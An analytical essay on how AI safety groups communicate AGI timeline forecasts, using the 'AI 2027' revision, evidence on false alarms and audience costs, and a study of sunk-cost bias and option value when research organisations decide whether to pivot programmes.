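The authors had held a survey to choose the title. One of them had favoured "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and in hindsight he thought only the last would have been better. A critic said he had thought at the time that the title traded credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, but he hadn't bothered to object. The author replied that they would probably have changed it if the critic had objected. Another participant thought the title mattered little. If AI had made dramatic progress by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the year against the authors, and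 if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

### The reported delay

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat slower than the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The group published its new forecasting model in December. On 6 January 2026 *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The next day eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end.

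The AI Futures Project published its clarification on 27 January. It accused several newspapers of three errors:

- They implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- They compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, such as Kokotajlo's median.
- They treated the default forecast on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

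The Independent, one of the newspapers it criticised, had quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the authors' timelines already extended past 2027 when they published, so a careful reader of that article could have spotted the mistake.

The authors accepted part of the blame, admitting that they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had become later, by two to three years in Kokotajlo's case, but their main error was about where the forecasts had started.

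In April the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### How officials and critics used it

The delay helped people who had disliked the scenario from the start. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, had called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argued that the United States had built its AI policy, and much of its economy, around a myth. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled. Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, and Marcus believed that the White House had picked up many of its ideas from podcasts.

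Marcus had a fair complaint about podcasts that hosted the authors but, by his account, refused to let him reply. But his conclusion went much further than the evidence. He wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was", whereas Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives transformative AI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in that term. A later median doesn't rule out an early arrival. Marcus also welcomed Kokotajlo's agreement that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, but by April Kokotajlo's median was back inside the decade.

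It is hard to tell how much influence the authors lost because of the revision itself. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, had already declared in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His reason was that five American companies were competing closely, which made it look less likely that one model would dominate, and not that a forecaster had changed his mind. Fortune (2025) reports that he also considered fears of job losses overhyped. An official who holds that view may quote a retraction, but he would probably have opposed the warning anyway. The revision could do more damage among officials who had been undecided, and they have less reason to post about it.

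### Whether to name a year

Ord warns that when a speaker names a year and it passes quietly, people stop believing the speaker. This could soon happen to Anthropic. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research expects events to have clearly falsified the company's prediction by the middle of that year. Redwood also finds the prediction hard to pin down, because some of Anthropic's statements sound like a probability above 50 per cent and others don't. It still expects very impressive systems by early 2027, perhaps enough to double the speed of research engineering at leading companies. The public could therefore see a famous forecast fail while AI is advancing quickly.

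Some people in AI safety reply that speakers have to mention early dates even if they are unlikely. If powerful AI arrives soon, governments must act now, whereas they will have other chances to prepare for a later arrival. Suppose being unprepared for an early arrival would do 20 times as much harm as the burden of preparing for it. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, a warning is clearly justified, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that powerful AI will not arrive by the early date.

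Ord's warning and this reply are compatible if listeners take in the 10 per cent figure, but many won't. An online post from mid-2025 urged people worried about AI to consider relaxing in 2028 if life still felt much as it did in 2025. Its author suspected that some of the alarm came more from emotional distress than from evidence. In the discussion, the author argued that most people treat a 10 per cent chance of disaster as either "it won't happen" or "it will", so publicity for an early scenario could move them from one mistake to the other. They also feared that repeated alarms would exhaust people, and that failed predictions would give people an excuse to dismiss better ones.

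Several commenters objected to the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would contradict very few of their forecasts. The author had heard almost entirely about the next few years and didn't know this, which suggests that even an interested reader can miss the later forecasts. Another pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but little evidence about how dangerous it will be. An organisation that has tied its whole case to a date will find that distinction hard to explain once the date has passed.

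### What false alarms do to trust

Weather services have worried for decades that people will ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. In areas where this ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher, after allowing for other factors. The study measured deaths and injuries, not how people responded to warnings, so it can't rule out that some other difference between the areas explains the higher deaths.

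Surveys have found much weaker effects. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four surveys. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents believed the rate was lower, and their impressions were unrelated to their own county's actual rate. The county's rate also did not predict whether they said they took shelter, though people may overstate how often they do so. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter studied residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and likewise found that earlier false alarms had little influence on decisions to evacuate.

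*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

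These results apply only partly to AI. A resident of Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year and see what follows. Residents also know that tornadoes exist, whereas nobody has seen AGI arrive. A listener with no other way to judge an AI forecaster may give one failed date more weight than a resident gives one false siren. The benefit of stating a probability seems more likely to carry over, though a minister listening to an AI forecast cannot learn from feedback that the probabilities are reliable, as a person salting roads can.

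### What people think of leaders who back down

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses by making a public threat and not carrying it out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked American adults about an invented crisis in which one country invades another. Some respondents read that the president stayed out, while others read that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the invasion ended the same way in both versions.

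That figure may measure more than the penalty for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that some respondents punish the president for making the threat in the first place. They separated the two penalties and found that people who dislike the use of force objected more to the threat, while those who favour it objected more to the retreat. An AI safety group may likewise lose some listeners by issuing a warning and others by withdrawing it.

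In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that a president who backed down lost less approval if he justified the retreat with new information. This is probably the most useful result for a forecaster, whose job is to respond to new information. It is also a reason to explain a revision on the day it is made, before someone else offers a worse explanation.

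The subject of the change matters too, at least for political parties. In *Principle vs. Pragmatism*, Tavits (2007) used election manifestos from 23 advanced democracies and found that parties tended to gain votes by shifting on practical economic questions and lose them by shifting on questions of principle. An organisation may therefore lose less support by revising a forecast it has presented as a technical estimate than by revising one it has made part of its identity. But the study is observational, and parties may shift when they expect to benefit.

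A military threat is an imperfect match for a forecast because a president chooses whether to carry out the threat, while a forecaster doesn't control when AGI arrives and can honestly say that the evidence changed. On the other hand, these experiments measure approval of an imaginary president immediately after participants read a short story. They don't show whether an official who lost an argument because of a revised forecast will keep dealing with the forecaster.

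### Messages that cost less to withdraw

A range of years is less likely to be wrong than a single year. In the hypothetical forecast above, someone who names 2027 has an 82 per cent chance of looking wrong, and will know by the end of that year. The chance falls to 20 per cent for someone who gives a range that is 80 per cent likely to contain the date.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words instead of numbers. This is evidence against the usual objection that the public finds uncertainty unconvincing. However, the experiments covered facts such as migration figures, so the result may not apply as well to a forecast that ranges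 over decades.

One reader of Ord's essay told friends that AI might bring catastrophe between 2030 and 2040, and felt they found this pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This gives officials a reason to prepare early without promising early arrival. Another reader proposed giving three dates, by which the chance of arrival is 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but the first reader thought this would confuse most people. Whatever form the range takes, it has to be in the title or the first sentence, because *AI 2027* expressed its uncertainty several times and people still remembered only the year.

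A conditional claim can remain valid when timelines change. An organisation might say that if an AI company comes close to automating its own research, the government should require outside tests before the company goes further. If that point arrives ten years later than expected, the organisation has nothing to withdraw. However, people may disagree about whether the condition has been met. Redwood Research notes that public evidence could lag behind if companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems, and some kinds of automation are hard to judge anyway. The organisation should therefore specify in advance how it will judge this, even at the risk of choosing a poor test.

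Announcing the dates of updates in advance makes a revision look less like an admission of error. If a group has said it will publish a new estimate every April and October, shifting the forecast to an earlier or later date is routine. The AI Futures Project has moved in this direction with its regular timeline updates. A reader of its clarification suggested also using standard words for probabilities, as intelligence analysts do, so that "likely" means the same thing each time.

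A drawback of regular updates is that they give journalists a new number to report even when little has changed. A group whose estimates have a random error of 5 points could prompt one headline about a delay and another about a speed-up within a year. It can limit the damage by publishing its current estimate on schedule but changing what it asks of governments only when the estimate crosses a trigger. The group can then revise its estimate without abandoning its campaign, which also removes the temptation to keep repeating a probability it no longer believes.

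The easiest message to maintain is one without a date. An organisation can argue that nobody yet knows how to control superhuman AI, that companies are trying to build it, and that governments should be able to stop them. None of these claims depends on whether the median forecast for its arrival is 2029 or 2034. But officials have many problems and will ask how soon this one will arrive. If the organisation refuses to answer, they may assume that the problem can wait, or take a date from someone less careful.

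The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is mainly about what should be done. Rodriguez and Cox, in their write-up of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as a proposal, not a prediction. It calls for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, to leave time for work on alignment and for sharing AI's benefits. If AGI arrives later than the authors expect, the proposal may become less urgent, but that wouldn't make it wrong. Still, a reader who sees only the title could mistake 2040 for the new forecast.

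## Telling the value of waiting from inertia and sunk-cost bias

An organisation inside its band keeps its programme because switching would lose more than it gains. Others keep theirs because they can't bear to write off past work or are too rigid to change. All of them can say that the evidence isn't strong enough yet, and they may sincerely believe it. The band could become an excuse for never changing anything unless an organisation can check why it is really waiting.

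### Why organisations stay too long

The sunk-cost fallacy, letting past spending affect a decision, breaks the rule set out by Heath (1995) that only future costs and benefits count.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested for the sunk-cost effect among theatre-goers. The first 60 people to buy a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. All of them could see the plays at no further charge, so the past payment seems to have affected their attendance. But the evidence is thin, because the final sample was only 54 people, the difference just passed a one-sided statistical test, and it disappeared in the second half of the season.

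Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect with an imaginary aircraft. Students decided whether a company should spend $1 million on a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a competitor was already selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million and the project was 90 per cent complete, 41 of 48 students said yes, compared with 10 of 60 when it had spent nothing. Later researchers objected that the two versions also differed in how close the project was to completion, and people may simply like to finish things.

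Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Their average estimate was 41 per cent when the company had already invested and 34 per cent when it hadn't. Past spending may therefore distort a group's own forecasts, so the group could follow its triggers exactly and still stay too long. Training may not help much, since students who had taken economics courses showed the effect as strongly as the others.

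Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action that is failing. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an investor. Those who felt responsible for an unsuccessful decision invested more in it than those whose decision had gone well. In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) described how this can become a cycle, as people try to recover from a setback by committing more to the same plan. However, the original finding may not be reliable. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, one that failed and one with mixed results.

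Organisations can also be slow to change when nobody in them has made a mistake. In the best-known account of this structural inertia, published in 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations survive by being reliable and accountable, which requires doing things in much the same way each time and so makes them hard to change. They judged inertia relative to how fast an organisation's surroundings change, so one that takes two years to reorganise might be flexible in a slow industry but rigid in AI. They also argued that reorganising raises the risk of failure. That risk is a switching cost, so some structural inertia is compatible with a sensible zone of inaction.

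### Firms that stay in losing markets

Both the sunk-cost fallacy and Dixit's model predict that a firm will be slow to leave a market it has invested heavily in. But in Dixit's model, the firm stays because the market may recover and re-entering would be expensive, so uncertainty should matter most when re-entry costs are high. Someone who stays only to avoid wasting past spending would do so even if the future were certain.

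O'Brien and Folta (2009) used this difference to compare the two explanations in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*. They studied 16,447 listed companies in 405 industries from 1985 to 2003. Each of their 167,795 records covered one company's business in one industry for one year, and the data included 4,038 exits, or about 2.4 per 100 records. They measured an industry's uncertainty by how much its companies' share prices fluctuated. They expected sunk costs to be high if the industry and the company spent heavily on research, and if the company had no closely related business that could reuse its staff and equipment.

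O'Brien and Folta found that when sunk costs were high, the predicted chance of exit was about 93 per cent lower in a very uncertain industry than in a very stable one. When sunk costs were low, uncertainty slightly raised the chance of exit. They argue that managers who merely used uncertainty as an excuse to stay would have done so in both cases.

This is good evidence that firms respond to the conditions that make waiting valuable, but it doesn't show that they leave at the right time. A firm could stay longer when sunk costs and uncertainty are high and still stay twice as long as it should. O'Brien and Folta suggest that competition helps eliminate irrational delay. Safety organisations face less competitive pressure, because a loyal funder can keep one running for years on the wrong programme.

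O'Brien and Folta conclude that managers are right to consider sunk costs, but their argument is about the cost of re-entering the market, which is a switching cost. Past spending is relevant only as evidence of how large that cost would be.

Intel's exit from the memory chip market in 1985 shows why a delay can be hard to interpret. Intel had built its business on these chips and kept making them for some time after they began to lose money. According to research that O'Brien and Folta cite, the company needed that time to move its skills to microprocessors. This transfer was a sign that Intel was preparing to leave, but an outsider who looked only at the losses could have mistaken the delay for inertia.

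### An experiment on delay

In *Hysteresis and Uncertainty*, Bragger and colleagues (1998) tested whether uncertainty itself makes people slower to quit. They asked 155 students to manage the marketing of a new medicine and invest up to $10,000 of imaginary money in each round. Students who quit could not return. After two profitable rounds, the product lost an average of $5,000 a round. Results stayed fairly close to that average for half the students and varied much more for the rest.

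The median student stayed for 12.2 rounds when results varied widely and 7.1 when they were steadier. Half the students in each group could pay $3,000 for a summary of past results and some general comments on future conditions. The median stay was 4.8 rounds for students who had this option and 13.42 for those who didn't.

This suggests that people stay partly to learn more, and leave sooner if they can learn another way. But Bragger and colleagues did not calculate the best time to quit, so their experiment can't show how much of the delay was reasonable. The offer of information may also have worked by making students stop and think. In an earlier study that Bragger and colleagues cite, people were less likely to escalate after a prompt to request information, even if they never received it.

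A 2007 study by Friedman and colleagues compared people's choices with rational models. O'Brien and Folta report that it found people tended to hold on too long, but that the effect was small, erratic and hard to produce. They add that people are less biased when they expect to answer for their decisions or take longer over them. But the participants in such experiments do not have careers and friendships that depend on the project, as the staff of a safety organisation often do.

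### Projects that nobody can prove have failed

*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) raises a more basic objection to using option theory for research. A financial option has an expiry date and a market price that its holder can't influence, whereas a research programme has neither. If a method fails on one problem, researchers can try another problem, a larger model or another year of work, so no result proves that the method could never succeed.

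Adner and Levinthal argue that a series of small investments is not a real option unless the organisation decides in advance what would make it stop. Without such a rule, an organisation may start a risky project because it can quit later, then never quit. One technology firm they spoke to had a "death row" of projects that kept going after it had formally agreed to end them.

They also distinguish between "holding the option" and "being the option". An executive with twenty projects can close one without much personal loss, but the manager who runs it may lose their job. In a small safety organisation, nearly everyone works on the programme under review, so perhaps only the board or a funder can judge it as the executive would.

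In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied that a rigid stopping rule ignores what an organisation learns along the way. They gave the example of a company team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. After discussions with McGrath, the team decided to start with small markets that would pay for the technology as it was. The company later moved the project into an existing business and closed the separate venture. Because it had committed less money, it could change direction more easily, even without a rigid rule.

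In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied that their critics were treating a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. Strict rules make it easier to stop but can also make an organisation abandon a useful discovery, and good management doesn't remove this trade-off.

A safety group's own work has almost no effect on when AGI arrives, so the group can decide in advance what timeline forecast would trigger a pivot, then wait for news. When it is judging a new research method, its experiments may reveal uses that nobody expected, so it has more reason to revise its rule for pivoting as it learns.

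The same disagreement underlies the online dispute about whether a research programme is easier to stop than to start. The advice to carry on despite doubts was originally about safety research that might do harm by making companies more willing to release unsafe systems. Whether a group should continue research of that kind can depend on how willing it is to stop the work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or do harm of 150. The group will learn which after a year, when a harmful programme will have done 20 of the 150. If the group is certain to stop a harmful programme at that point, continuing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40. If the chance that it will stop is only 50 per cent, the expected value falls to 7.5. If that chance is below about 38 per cent, the expected value is negative and the group should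 stop now.

A group's record is some evidence of its willingness to close programmes. Adner and Levinthal expect firms that really use options to abandon more projects, and to abandon them earlier. A group that has never closed a programme should be cautious about any argument that relies on its ability to close one later.

### Testing the reasons for staying

Suppose a team of eight has moved from theory suited to long timelines to testing current AI models for dangerous abilities, a programme designed for short ones. The team uses the long-horizon agenda model, in which switching in either direction loses 0.25 team-years. When it began testing, it wrote down that it would return to theory if its probability of short timelines fell to 34 per cent.

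Two years later the estimate is 30 per cent, but the team is still testing models. Its director lowered the exit trigger to 28 per cent when the estimate reached 36, and now proposes lowering it again, to 22. She gives three reasons for staying: the team has spent $1.5 million on its testing software, a return would be harder because two theorists have left, and an important result is due in nine months.

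The team did well to write down its trigger before the evidence turned against the programme. Otherwise its members might now remember the trigger as 28 per cent. McGrath and colleagues list similar practices that help organisations end projects, such as publicly stating a spending limit and setting minimum targets.

It is a warning sign if a team moves its trigger whenever the evidence approaches it, but the team may have a good reason. To check, the team can work out what switching cost would justify the new figure. In the table, the cost of starting the short-timeline programme stays at 0.25 team-years, and only the cost of returning to theory changes.

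| Cost of returning to theory | Exit trigger | Entry trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 team-years | 34% | 66% |
| 0.40 team-years | 32% | 67% |
| 0.77 team-years | 28% | 69% |
| 1.43 team-years | 22% | 72% |

Suppose the team estimates that the theorists' departure has increased the output it would lose by going back to 0.4 team-years. That loss justifies an exit trigger of 32 per cent, so at 30 per cent the team should go back. A trigger of 28 per cent would be justified only if going back lost more than nine months of the whole team's output, and a trigger of 22 per cent only if it lost about 17 months.

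The director also left the entry trigger at 66 per cent, although a higher cost of returning or a more volatile estimate would raise it too. She moved only the trigger that was about to force a change, which suggests that she chose the conclusion first.

The $1.5 million is a sunk cost, so it gives the team no reason to stay. Losing the theorists matters, but the 32 per cent trigger already includes that loss. If the director uses it again to argue for staying even below 32 per cent, she is counting it twice.

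The team could also ask whether a newcomer would keep the programme. They should assume that the newcomer inherits the same staff, software and switching costs, because otherwise almost any waiting will look irrational. At 40 per cent, for example, someone founding a new organisation should choose theory, but a newcomer taking over this team should continue testing. At 30 per cent, the newcomer should return to theory.

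The newcomer should make a forecast before seeing the team's, because the team's past investment may have inflated its forecast. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) reports a study of a working organisation that found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one. If the team can't spare anyone, a researcher from another group could make the forecast.

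The team should ask what it expects to learn by waiting. Tewari, drawing on Adner and Levinthal, notes that a real option has to lead to a meaningful later decision. If no likely result would change the team's plans, waiting has no option value, even if the team learns a lot about other things.

Suppose the result due in nine months would raise the estimate to 60 per cent if favourable and lower it to 25 otherwise. The estimate is 30 per cent today, so the chance of a favourable result must be one in seven. If the team stays for nine months, it expects to lose 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 team-years. If the result is then favourable, waiting will have saved the team at most the 0.65 team-years that switching to theory and back would take. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.65/7, or about 0.09 team-years, so the team should not wait. If the result were due in three months, the expected loss would be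 only 0.05 team-years, and the team would do better to wait.

A team may be right to stay even when these checks expose its reasons as bad. If the estimate were 45 per cent, the team should continue testing even if the director gave the same poor argument about the $1.5 million. O'Brien and Folta point out that people can also quit too soon because of what they have spent. A team anxious to prove it has no sunk-cost bias could abandon its programme at 45 per cent and lose months of work for very little gain.
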